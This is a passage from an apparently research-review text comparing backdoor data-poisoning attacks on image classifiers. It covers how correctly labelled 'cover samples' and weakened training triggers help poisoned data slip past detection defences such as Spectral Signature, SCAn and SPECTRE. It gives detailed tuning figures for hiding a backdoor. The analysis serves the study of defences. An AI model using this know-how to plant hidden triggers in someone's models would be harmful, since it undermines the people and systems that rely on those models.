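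The revised attack puts a nearly transparent trigger on the payload samples and an opaque one on the cover samples, instead of using an identical trigger in both groups. The attacker uses the opaque trigger at test time. Because the network learns to respond to a faint trigger on the source class, a stronger one should work better there. The cover samples train the network to ignore the full-strength trigger on other classes. The change cut the false-trigger rate to 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on GTSRB, and raised the attack success rate to 95.3% and 95.9%. On faces, the success rate rose to 86.1%, still with no false triggers.

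Two other results fit the idea that the network has to learn a combination. Both the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate went up with more source classes. Wang and colleagues think this is because the network learns more source-agnostic behaviour. A larger network, ResNet-50, had a slightly higher attack success rate and fewer false triggers than the eight-layer network they used for their main CIFAR-10 tests.

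The worst results come from *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026), which attacked spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses. These networks often process recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness over time. The triggers alter only a recording's timing. "Latency" delays it, "rate" changes its playback speed and "jitter" swaps frames. In the source-specific version, triggered recordings from the source classes had the target label, while those from the remaining classes kept their correct labels. The correctly labeled triggered recordings served as cover samples, although Miah and colleagues don't use that name or say how many there were.

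They tested this version on CIFAR10-DVS, which has ten classes, with three of them as source classes.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate | Clean accuracy, all classes | Clean accuracy, source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 83.67% | 28.00% | 67.1% | 49.67% |
| Rate | 79.00% | 41.33% | 68.2% | 54.00% |
| Jitter | 80.67% | 26.83% | 67.4% | 51.67% |

The same kinds of trigger had success rates of about 99% to 100% on this dataset when they were meant to work on every class. With triggers meant only for the source classes, the success rate was lower on those classes, and the triggers still often worked on the others. Miah and colleagues conclude that the training approach needs further modification.

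Accuracy on untriggered recordings from the source classes was also 14 to 17 points below the overall figure. Some of this gap may have existed before the attack, because the three classes could be harder to recognise. Miah and colleagues don't give a clean network's accuracy on them. The clean network's overall accuracy was 71.0%, and the attack lowered it by 2.8 to 3.9 points. If the ten classes are equal in size and the whole loss fell on the three source classes, their accuracy would have dropped by 9 to 13 points, which is most of the gap. A plausible cause of such a drop is that the network sometimes mistakes normal timing in a source-class recording for the trigger and predicts the target class.

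Several features of the experiment could explain the false triggers. It used three source classes out of ten and a small network with two convolutional layers, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that both choices make false triggers more likely. A change in timing may also be harder for the network to combine with an object's identity than a coloured patch is.

Another possible cause is that Miah and colleagues seem to include the target class in their correctly labelled triggered recordings, as Qi and colleagues' labelling rule does, because they define this set as covering every class outside the source classes. If they drew evenly from the seven remaining classes, one in seven of these recordings would have linked the trigger to the target class, counteracting the others. Wang and colleagues avoided this by excluding the target class.

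## Cover samples drawn at random from every class

The backdoor that Qi and colleagues presented in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, has no source class. The attacker wants the trigger to make the network assign any image to the target class. The cover samples are meant to make payload samples harder to distinguish from clean ones inside the trained network. They come from the same classes as the payload samples, so they don't restrict the trigger to particular classes, and there is no false-trigger rate for them to lower.

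### Labels set by chance

Each triggered picture, whatever its class, keeps its correct label with probability $\eta$, the conservatism ratio, and otherwise gets the target label. Two stop signs with the square can therefore get different labels by chance, whereas in Tang and colleagues' attack the type of sign determines the label.

Drawing cover samples from every class changes the error count. Suppose an attacker adds 150 payload samples and 150 cover samples to CIFAR-10, with 15 of each from each of the ten classes. The correct label for the 30 pictures from the target class is already the target label, so only the other 270 can cause errors. As before, assume that the network classifies every picture without a trigger correctly.

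| Rule | Errors on payload samples | Errors on cover samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trigger means the target class | 0 | 135 | 135 |
| Ignore the trigger | 135 | 0 | 135 |
| A trigger means the target class on four of the nine other classes | 75 | 60 | 135 |

Adding the class to the rule doesn't help. Each of the nine classes has 15 triggered pictures with one label and 15 with the other, so a rule that uses only the trigger and the class mislabels 15 pictures per class. With Tang and colleagues' cover samples, the narrow rule made no errors.

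To get below 135, the network has to use details that differ between pictures of the same class, such as the angle of a truck or the colour of the sky behind it. Because the labels are random, they have no real connection to these details. The network can only memorise the pictures or pick up accidental patterns, and neither would help it much with a new picture.

Until the network has memorised the 270 pictures, it does best by splitting its probability between the target class and the correct class. If it gives each a probability of one half, the loss on each picture is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for a total of 187. If it instead learns that any trigger means the target class and leaves the correct class a probability of only 0.001, the 135 cover samples alone add a loss of about 933. Training should therefore make the trigger's signal roughly balance the picture's ordinary features.

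### Why this might reduce latent separability

Qi and colleagues give two reasons to expect payload samples to move closer to clean ones, one for each of their explanations of why the two separate. Both reasons are unproven intuitions.

If the trigger overrides everything else in a picture, the network can't fit the cover samples, so it has to learn a weaker trigger signal. A weaker signal should displace the payload samples less. The loss calculation above suggests the same.

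Cover samples also prevent a shortcut. No rule based on the trigger alone fits the data, so the network has to combine the trigger with something else in the picture. Qi and colleagues expect the latent representation of a triggered picture to become a more balanced mixture of the two.

The second argument is incomplete because a network that uses both the trigger and the details of a truck doesn't have to place the truck's representation near those of real airplanes, even if "airplane" is the target class. It could place the memorised pictures in a separate region that the last layer also labels "airplane". Only experiments can show whether the memorised pictures actually mix with real airplanes.

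### Weaker triggers in training than at test time

A trigger that only balances a picture's ordinary features will often fail. In the simple score model from the source-specific attack, suppose the correct class leads the target class by 6 to 10 points, depending on the picture, and the trigger adds 8 points to the target class. If the leads are spread evenly over that range, the trigger works only on the half of the pictures where the lead is below 8 points.

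Qi and colleagues address this problem with an asymmetric trigger. Both payload and cover samples carry a weakened version in training, and the attacker uses the full version at test time. In the example, the cover samples limit the weakened trigger to adding 8 points. If the full trigger has twice the effect, it adds 16 points and works on every picture.

This relies on the network responding more strongly to a stronger trigger. Chen and colleagues observed this in their 2017 attack on face recognition, where the success rate rose with the opacity of the trigger. In one test, they blended a pair of purple sunglasses into 57 training pictures at 20% opacity and used fully opaque sunglasses at test time, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues used a faint trigger in training so that people wouldn't notice it, while Qi and colleagues weaken the trigger mainly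 to offset the effect of the cover samples.

Wang and colleagues put an opaque trigger on their cover samples. Doing so here would work against the attacker, who has no source class and wants the full-strength trigger to be effective on images from every class.

Qi and colleagues also put different parts of the trigger in different training images. They expect this to scatter the payload samples in the latent space instead of letting them form one easily found cluster. At test time the attacker uses several parts together, and their effects should add up.

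### The blended and patch versions

Adap-Blend, or Adaptive-Blend, uses a faint image of Hello Kitty laid over the whole picture as its trigger. Qi and colleagues started from this trigger because the plain blended attack, Blend, separated payload samples from clean ones less than the other attacks they examined. Its opacity is 0.15 in training and 0.2 at test time. The attacker cuts the trigger into a grid of 16 pieces and puts a random half of them on each of the 300 triggered training pictures. Eight pieces can be chosen from 16 in 12,870 ways, so few of these pictures carry the same selection.

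The training trigger has half the pieces of the full trigger, at three quarters of the opacity, so it should change a picture 37.5% as much. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ratio on CIFAR-10, where the total change in pixel values was 87.0 in training and 232 at test time.

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), a paper on identifying poisoned data, keeps Adap-Blend's conservatism ratio of 1/2 in its version of the attack, giving the target label to half of the triggered samples.

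Adap-Patch, or Adaptive-Patch, uses four small patches. Each training picture gets one at random, at 20% to 50% opacity. At test time, the attacker pastes two of the four on the picture at full opacity. Patches usually cause more separation than blended images, so Qi and colleagues raised the conservatism ratio to 2/3.

Qi and colleagues had to adjust both versions for other datasets. For GTSRB, they chose a different pair of test-time patches and raised the payload of Adap-Patch to 0.5% of the training set. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with much larger pictures, the Hello Kitty trigger was too weak, so they replaced it with random noise. They also had to make the training patches fully opaque and increase the payload to 1%. The table compares their attack success rates with those Tajalli and colleagues measured on a larger network at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

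| Dataset | Adap-Blend, Qi and colleagues | Adap-Blend, Tajalli and colleagues | Adap-Patch, Qi and colleagues | Adap-Patch, Tajalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 87.9% | 97.5% | 92.2% |
| GTSRB | 82.2% | – | 63.1% | – |
| Imagenette | 60.8% | 54.4% | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | – | 82.0% | – | 3.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | – | 81.6% | – | 0.3% |

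Adap-Blend remained fairly effective. Yang and colleagues also achieved a 90.6% success rate with it on CIFAR-10, although their detector was 98% accurate against it. Adap-Patch failed almost completely in the 2026 tests outside CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues' stronger patches and larger payload probably explain most of the difference between their Imagenette results and the 2026 ones.

Raising the poisoning rate didn't reliably help either. When Tajalli and colleagues raised it to 5%, the success rate of Adap-Patch rose on the three datasets where the attack had failed, but only to between 20% and 67%. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell to 30.1% for Adap-Patch and 53.9% for Adap-Blend. So asymmetric triggers don't always make up for the reduction in attack success that cover samples cause.

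### Separating the effect of the cover samples

When the complete attacks work, they seem to reduce latent separability. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues measured silhouette scores of 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch, compared with 0.26 for Blend. Tajalli and colleagues found 0.15 and 0.05, compared with 0.28 for Blend, although they computed the score on a two-dimensional map of the latent representations. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) plots the representations from another network and also shows payload and clean samples mixed for Adap-Blend but separate for Blend.

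A low score can be misleading, because a backdoor that the network never learned also leaves little separation. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 at the 0.3% poisoning rate, Adap-Patch scored 0.06, but its success rate was only 3.0%.

These comparisons also change two things at once. Adap-Blend adds cover samples to Blend and alters its trigger, which is fainter and incomplete in training. Qi and colleagues therefore removed each component in turn and ran SPECTRE, a defence that Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) designed to find payload samples by their unusual latent representations. With plain Blend, which has neither component, the results cover all four combinations. Every attack used 150 payload samples, and each figure is an average of three runs.

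| Cover samples | Altered trigger | Attack success rate | Payload removed by SPECTRE | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| No | Yes | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Yes | No | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The cover samples account for most of the evasion. Adding them lowered the share of payload that SPECTRE removed by 68 percentage points with the ordinary trigger and by 60 with the altered trigger. Altering the trigger lowered the share by 29 points without cover samples and by 21 with them.

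The cover samples also accounted for the entire drop in attack success rate, which fell 37 points to 52.1% with the ordinary trigger. That is close to what pure hedging would produce, though this may be a coincidence. Altering the trigger recovered 24 of those points, but it didn't change the success rate when there were no cover samples, apparently because there was no loss to recover.

It is unlikely that SPECTRE missed the payload only because the cover samples had weakened the backdoor. In another of Qi and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE removed most of the payload from plain Blend even when that backdoor was similarly weak. With 100 payload samples instead of 150, plain Blend had a success rate of 81.4%, not far above Adap-Blend's 76.5%, and SPECTRE removed 97.0% of the payload. With 50 payload samples, the success rate was 69.7%, and SPECTRE removed 84.0%.

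The component test doesn't separate the effect of the altered trigger's lower opacity from that of its missing pieces, and it covers only one dataset, one network and one defence. For Adap-Patch, Qi and colleagues ran a similar comparison, using the same patches for training and testing but leaving out the cover samples. The success rate was 100% without cover samples and 98.8% with them. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the payload without them and none with them. The cover samples reduced the success rate much less here than in Adap-Blend, perhaps because two opaque patches are so much stronger than one faint one.

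### Adding cover samples to the M-Way attack

Qi and colleagues also added cover samples to the M-Way attack. This attack comes from *DBA*, a paper by Xie and colleagues on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared network without pooling their data. Hayase and colleagues describe a version for ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker divides the payload into $m$ groups and changes one pixel in each picture, using a different pixel for each group. At test time, the attacker changes all $m$ pixels at once.

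M-Way's trigger thus already varies between training pictures and is stronger at test time, which alone partly hides the poison. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, Tran and colleagues' defence removed 94% of the payload when every poisoned picture had the same altered pixel. When the same amount of poison was split into two groups, the defence missed most of the payload.

Qi and colleagues compared two versions of an attack. Both had 150 payload samples, and one also had 150 cover samples. The success rate was 87.7% without cover samples and 73.8% with them. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 91.3% and 91.0%.

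| Defence | Payload removed, no cover samples | Payload removed, with cover samples | Success after defence, no cover samples | Success after defence, with cover samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 33.3% | 19.0% | 4.7% | 66.6% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 0% | 87.8% | 73.8% |
| SCAn | 55.3% | 0% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| SPECTRE | 64.0% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 62.5% |

Because the M-Way trigger was already asymmetric and varied, the cover samples are the likely cause of these differences. They lowered attack success by about 14 points, similar to the 12.5 points lost in Adap-Blend with the altered trigger. Activation Clustering found nothing in either version, so against that defence the cover samples only weakened the attack.

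The last two columns probably exaggerate how much better hidden the payload was, so the elimination rates are a better guide. Spectral Signature removed only a third of the payload from the version without cover samples, yet the success rate fell from 87.7% to 4.7%. Pixel triggers seem to need most of their payload to be effective, so a modest difference in the amount removed can determine whether the backdoor still works.

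### The same triggers with a source class

Triggered pictures with correct labels don't always hide the payload samples. Qi and colleagues combined Adap-Patch's four patches with the source-specific labelling from Tang and colleagues' attack, and kept two cover samples for each payload sample. SPECTRE removed 99.3% of the combined attack's 150 payload samples but none of Adap-Patch's. With 50 payload samples, it removed 90.0% for the combined attack and 6.0% for Adap-Patch.

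This result also shows that the intuition about shortcuts is incomplete. A source-specific backdoor forces the network to combine the trigger with features of the picture, yet the payload still stood out. Mixing the labels within each class may make the difference, because it rules out any simple combination of trigger and class. But the two attacks also differ in where the payload comes from, and payload samples from a single class may form a tighter group than samples from every class. An attack with payload from every class and cover samples from only a few could help distinguish these explanations.

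## Whether cover samples hide poisoned data from cluster analysis

SPECTRE removed almost all the payload samples from a version of TaCT but none from Adap-Patch, although both attacks used the same four patches. Other defences give different results on the same attacks, partly because each tests for a different kind of gap between payload and clean samples. Payload samples are therefore "inseparable" only under a particular measure of separation.

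### Four measures of separation

Principal component analysis (PCA) can project latent representations onto a plane so that people can look at them. It uses the plane along which the points vary most, so the plot doesn't show a payload that stands apart only in some other direction. Hayase and colleagues give an example from an M-Way attack with two pixels and 250 payload samples. The payload looked just like the clean samples on the PCA plane. The two groups were separate on the plane that best distinguished them, but PCA didn't select that plane because the points varied less along it.

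The silhouette score uses distances in the full space. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and $b$ its average distance to the points in the other group. The point's score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the whole set is the average over all points. If $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 5, the score is 0.2. A score near zero means that points are about as close to the other group as to their own.

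Qi and colleagues calculate this score knowing which samples are payload. Chen and colleagues, who designed Activation Clustering, apply the same formula to two clusters their method finds without that knowledge, and suggest a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 for calling a class poisoned. Adap-Blend's score of 0.107 therefore can't be compared with that threshold.

A low silhouette score also doesn't rule out a clean split. Suppose two groups of points in 64 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres lie 6 apart along a single direction. Points in the same group are then about 11.3 apart and points in different groups about 12.8, because variation in the other 63 directions makes up most of both distances. The silhouette score is therefore only about 0.12, yet a flat boundary halfway between the centres would put all but about one point in 740 on the correct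 side.

A fitted linear boundary can reveal a gap like that. Qi and colleagues used a support vector machine to fit one to latent representations labeled as payload or not. They then measured how far each point lay from the boundary. A defender couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know which samples were payload.

The elimination rate, the share of the payload that a defence removes, is the measure closest to what a defender cares about, but it depends on how many samples the defence deletes. Even if Spectral Signature deleted its 225 samples per CIFAR-10 class at random, it would remove about 4.4% of a 150-sample payload.

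### How the four defences work

The four defences differ in how they look for a separate group among samples that share a label.

Activation Clustering compresses each representation to a few numbers and then uses 2-means to divide the class into two clusters. The algorithm returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggest checking the silhouette score, checking whether one cluster is unusually small, or training a new network without a cluster to see whether it assigns that cluster's samples to another class. Qi and colleagues use the size rule and delete any cluster that holds less than 35% of its class.

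Spectral Signature finds the one direction in which a class varies most, scores each sample by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and deletes the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this kind of method works if

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the centres of the clean and payload groups, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the payload's share of the class. If the payload makes up 3% of the class, the centres have to be about $14\sigma$ apart. At 11%, about $7.4\sigma$ is enough. The method can succeed with smaller gaps than these, and Tran and colleagues call the constant somewhat arbitrary, but the formula shows why a small payload is harder to find.

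SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) compares classes with one another. Tang and colleagues assume that a picture's representation is the sum of an identity, shared by every picture in its class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose, that follows the same distribution in all classes. SCAn estimates this distribution from a small set of clean pictures. It then scores each class by how much better two identities fit it than one, and flags any class whose score is far from the others.

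SPECTRE first reduces the number of dimensions and estimates the average and spread of the clean samples with statistics that a few outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the space so that clean samples vary equally in every direction, which magnifies any gap between clean and poisoned samples in directions where the clean ones varied little. Finally, it scores samples by how far they stand out and deletes the highest-scoring ones from only the class that looks most contaminated.

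### Cover samples from outside the source class

Tang and colleagues argued in 2019 that source-specific backdoors undermine cluster analysis. They plotted the target class on its first two principal components. Payload and clean samples formed separate groups without cover samples, but mingled when the attack included TaCT's cover samples.

They then trained 1,376 networks with TaCT on GTSRB, using 32 different triggers for each of the 43 target classes. Each training set had about 800 payload samples from one source class and 400 cover samples from two others. On CIFAR-10, they trained 320 networks with 1,000 payload samples and 1,500 cover samples from three classes. The table shows how often each defence wrongly flagged a clean class when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the contaminated ones.

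| Dataset | Defence | False positives, source-agnostic attack | False positives, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% |
| GTSRB | SCAn | 0% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Activation Clustering | 0% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SCAn | 0% | 0% |

In a network with 42 clean classes, a false-positive rate of 77.5% means about 33 false alarms, too many for Activation Clustering to be useful. SCAn would raise about one false alarm in every 16 such networks. Both defences use the same kind of latent representation, so it still contained the information needed to detect TaCT. TaCT hid the payload from 2-means clustering, much more thoroughly on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

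Qi and colleagues tested TaCT on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples and 150 cover samples, and concluded that it leaves a notable separation between poisoned and clean samples. The silhouette score was 0.287, slightly higher than for a plain blended-image attack. SCAn and SPECTRE removed all the payload samples, and SPECTRE also did so when there were only 50 or 100.

The two simpler defences did less well. Spectral Signature removed 62.9% of TaCT's payload, but the roughly 56 samples it left were enough to keep the attack success rate at 96.4%. Activation Clustering removed an average of 33.1% over three runs. The average success rate after retraining was 65.2%, about two thirds of the original 96.5%, so Activation Clustering probably removed nearly everything in one run and nothing in the other two.

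The two groups' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Both found that TaCT can defeat Activation Clustering and that SCAn can detect TaCT on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues emphasise the first result, and Qi and colleagues emphasise the second. Tang and colleagues also measure whether a defence flags the right class, while Qi and colleagues measure how many payload samples it removes.

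Some of the remaining difference may come from the triggers. Tang and colleagues found that a small trigger in the centre of the picture mixed the representations most, although SCAn still detected a two-by-two-pixel square there. Training may also matter, since Qi and colleagues point out that TaCT's payload remains clearly separate when the network trains with standard data augmentation, which randomly shifts, flips or rotates the pictures.

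TaCT's cover samples might still reduce separation somewhat. TaCT's silhouette score is well below the 0.474 of a source-agnostic attack with an opaque patch. But the two attacks use different triggers, and TaCT takes all its payload from one class, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cover samples.

### Cover samples from every class

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, with silhouette scores of only about 0.1, did much better on CIFAR-10. None of the four defences removed more than 13.3% of their payload. The table sets each attack beside its counterpart without cover samples. (Plain Blend also has a stronger training trigger than Adap-Blend.)

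| Defence | Blend | Adap-Blend | Four patches, no cover samples | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 53.8% | 13.3% | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 94.7% | 0% |

Activation Clustering's results don't show whether cover samples hide the payload, because the method also failed without them. With a payload of about 3% of the class, 2-means can easily split the clean samples in half instead of isolating the payload. SCAn likewise detected nothing in plain Blend. The evidence that cover samples hide the payload comes from Spectral Signature and SPECTRE, and from SCAn's results on the patches.

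Even there, the hiding was incomplete. Spectral Signature's catch rates of 13.3% and 10.0% are two to three times what random deletion would achieve. SPECTRE did worse on Adap-Patch than random deletion from the target class, which should have caught six or seven of the 150 payload samples. SPECTRE probably picked the wrong class, so Adap-Patch may have concealed the target class as well as the poisoned samples.

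Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without data augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the defence, so these low rates don't come from an unlucky choice of training procedure. The rates do vary with the network. On VGG-16, which has a longer latent representation, Spectral Signature removed 59.3% of Adap-Blend's payload and 53.3% of Adap-Patch's. On MobileNet-V2, whose representation is longer still, it removed only about 3% of each. The other three defences found nothing on either network.

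On Imagenette, which has larger images, SPECTRE removed all the payload samples from the plain blended and plain patch attacks, but none from Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch.

### Conflicting results on GTSRB

On GTSRB, the difference between TaCT and the other two attacks shrinks. Qi and colleagues used a payload of 0.5% of the training set for the two patch attacks and 0.3% for the others.

| Attack on GTSRB | Spectral Signature | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
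|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT | 97.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blend | 70.9% | 84.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Input-aware trigger | 96.2% | 75.9% | 84.8% | 0% |
| Adap-Blend | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opaque patch | 100% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Adap-Patch | 74.4% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |

SCAn and SPECTRE had removed all of TaCT's payload on CIFAR-10 but removed none of it here, where TaCT was as well hidden from them as Adap-Blend. This is weak evidence that TaCT's cover samples hid the payload, because both defences also missed plain Blend, which has no cover samples.

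Spectral Signature removed nearly all of TaCT's payload, although Tang and colleagues had said, without showing the results, that this defence doesn't work against TaCT. It also deleted 17.8% of the clean pictures. The defence deletes a fixed number of samples from each class, and this is a larger share of most GTSRB classes because they are much smaller than CIFAR-10's. Deleting that many samples at random from an average-sized target class would remove about 17% of the payload, and more in a smaller class.

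Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), a team that largely overlaps with the first, ran the four defences again with a bigger network, ResNet-18. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, they report results that reverse several of the earlier ones. In the table, the first figure in each pair is from the original test and the second is from the retest.

| Dataset | Attack | SCAn | SPECTRE |
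|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 0% → 0% | 6.9% → 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 0% → 0% | 0% → 77.8% |
| GTSRB | TaCT | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| GTSRB | Blend | 0% → 95.5% | 0% → 98.7% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 35.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

SCAn now missed TaCT on CIFAR-10 and caught it on GTSRB, the reverse of its earlier results. SPECTRE found most of the payload in Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, where those attacks had seemed best hidden. Activation Clustering removed 99.5% of TaCT's payload on GTSRB, up from none.

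**Payload count.** This probably explains part of the conflict on GTSRB. SCAn's score adds up, over all samples in a class, how much better two centres fit than one. If it divides the class correctly, the total is

$$J=\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\Delta^2$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of clean and payload samples and $\Delta$ is the distance between their centres, measured relative to the normal variation. An average GTSRB class has about 912 pictures. Tang and colleagues' 800 payload samples would give a score of $426\Delta^2$, while the 118 in Qi and colleagues' first test would give only $105\Delta^2$. With the same gap between the groups, the signal is about four times weaker.

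The retest probably used a larger payload for TaCT and Blend than the first test did, which would help explain why SCAn now caught them. Spectral Signature deletes more clean data when the payload is larger. In the first GTSRB test, it deleted about 18% at a payload of 0.3% and about 25% at 0.5%. In the retest, it deleted 25.3% for TaCT and 38.4% for Blend.

The number of payload samples can't explain the reversals on CIFAR-10, because it appears to have been about the same in both tests of these attacks. Spectral Signature deleted about 4.4% of the clean images in each test, which suggests that each used about 150 payload samples.

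ResNet-18 has 11.2 million adjustable weights, compared with 270,000 in the ResNet-20 of the first test. In plots by Qi and colleagues, Adap-Blend's payload is much more distinct in the larger network, which is consistent with SPECTRE's improvement on CIFAR-10. But SPECTRE also deleted more in the retest, about 2% of the clean pictures instead of 0.5%, so the larger network may not account for all of the improvement. The clearer separation also doesn't explain why SCAn stopped detecting TaCT. SCAn may have become less reliable with a longer latent representation, because it has to estimate the normal variation in every dimension from a small clean set.

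In the first GTSRB test, Qi and colleagues flagged a class when its SCAn score exceeded $e$, or about 2.7. Tang and colleagues use a higher threshold of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The lower threshold should flag more classes, so a strict threshold doesn't explain SCAn's misses in that test.

SPECTRE's scores of zero on GTSRB seem to come from failing to identify the target class. In the retest, it deleted between 3.5% and 5.5% of the clean pictures in the tests of TaCT, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, but no payload samples. Deleting that many pictures from the right class would almost certainly have removed some payload samples. Hayase and colleagues' method had always picked the right class when the attack success rate was above 33%, but they tested it on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size.

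Cover samples may have contributed to this mistake. In the same retest, SPECTRE removed at least 98% of the payload from four other attacks on GTSRB, including plain Blend. The only other attack on which it scored zero was WaNet, which also adds correctly labelled pictures with a version of the trigger. Triggered pictures spread across other classes could make those classes look contaminated and cause SPECTRE to miss the target class. On CIFAR-10, however, it found most of the payload in all three attacks with cover samples, so cover samples alone aren't enough to make it fail.

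According to the retest paper, data augmentation amplifies latent separation. Flips and crops suit CIFAR-10, while rotations suit GTSRB, where flipping a traffic sign can change its meaning. This could explain some of the difference in results between the datasets. It explains the zeros in the first test less convincingly if Qi and colleagues followed their general procedure there, which was to train networks with and without augmentation and report the better result.

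Each figure is an average over three runs, which can differ greatly by chance. In the retest on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signature removed 51.6% of Adap-Blend's payload on average, with a standard deviation of 30.4 points. For TaCT, the average was 25.3% and the standard deviation 28.3 points.

Across both tests, Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of Adap-Blend's payload on either dataset. By contrast, three of the four defences removed at least 99% of TaCT's payload in at least one setting, and the fourth, Spectral Signature, removed up to 98.7%.

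### The difference that remains

Qi and colleagues fitted a boundary between clean and payload samples, which tests how separable they are without relying on a defence to choose the right class or threshold. On CIFAR-10, the payload samples of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch lay much closer to the clean samples than payload samples did in the corresponding attacks without cover samples, but they still didn't fully overlap with the clean samples.

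Some of that gap could be an artefact of fitting the boundary and measuring the gap on the same points. If 150 payload samples and 5,000 clean ones came from the same distribution in 64 dimensions, their averages would still differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation along the direction that best separated them. Fitting the boundary to half the points and measuring the gap on the other half would remove this effect.

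Qi and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows which samples are poisoned can still see a difference between the distributions of payload and clean samples, though a greatly reduced one. They write that attackers who control the training process have made the two fully indistinguishable, and they leave open whether an attacker who can only poison the data could do the same.

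## How the number of cover samples changes attack success and detection

Adding more cover samples can make the payload harder to detect, but it can also stop the trigger from working.

### Converting the units

Researchers report the number of cover samples in different ways. Tang and colleagues give payload and cover samples as shares of the training set. Qi and colleagues sometimes do the same, and sometimes give the share of triggered images that keep their correct labels. Wang and colleagues, who designed the CASSOCK attacks, give shares of each class. The table shows all of these as cover ratios.

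| Attack | Stated amount | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TaCT on GTSRB | Payload 2% of the training set, cover samples 0.1% to 1% | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Adap-Blend | 1/2 of triggered pictures keep their labels | 1 |
| Adap-Patch | 2/3 of triggered pictures keep their labels | 2 |
| Adap-Patch on GTSRB | Payload 0.5% of the training set, cover samples 1% | 2 |
| CASSOCK on CIFAR-10 | 5% of the source class, 5% of the eight cover classes | 8 |
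| CASSOCK on GTSRB | 5% of the source class, 5% of the 41 cover classes | About 41 |

The percentages in the last two rows can mislead. On CIFAR-10, "5% payload and 5% cover samples" means 250 payload samples and 2,000 cover samples. The ratios in these rows are also uncertain. They follow Wang and colleagues' algorithm, which draws cover samples as a percentage of all the pictures outside the source and target classes. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues write that there are as many cover samples as payload samples, which would make the ratio 1.

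### More cover samples with the same payload

Qi and colleagues kept Adap-Blend's payload at 150 samples on CIFAR-10 and raised the number of cover samples from 0 to 450. They then ran SPECTRE, deleted the samples it flagged, and trained a new network on the rest.

| Cover samples | Cover ratio | Attack success rate | Payload removed by SPECTRE | Success rate after cleaning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
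| 0 | 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.33 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 1 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 1.33 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 250 | 1.67 | 70.4% | 0% | 68.5% |
| 300 | 2 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 350 | 2.33 | 60.9% | 0% | 68.7% |
| 400 | 2.67 | 58.0% | 0% | 64.0% |
| 450 | 3 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Adding the first 200 cover samples lowered attack success by about 15 points and hid the payload from SPECTRE completely. Adding the next 250 lowered success by almost another 18 points without hiding the payload any better, at least from this defence.

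The success rate after cleaning peaks at 78.2% with 200 cover samples, then varies between 57.9% and 68.7% with no clear trend. In four of the six rows where SPECTRE removed no payload, the backdoor worked better after cleaning than before. SPECTRE still deletes 225 pictures from one class in these tests. If it picks the wrong class, it can delete some cover samples, which would strengthen the backdoor. But this effect should be small, because a class holds only about a tenth of the cover samples. Chance differences between training runs probably explain most of the variation, since in one row the success rate was almost 8 points lower after cleaning even though all the payload remained.

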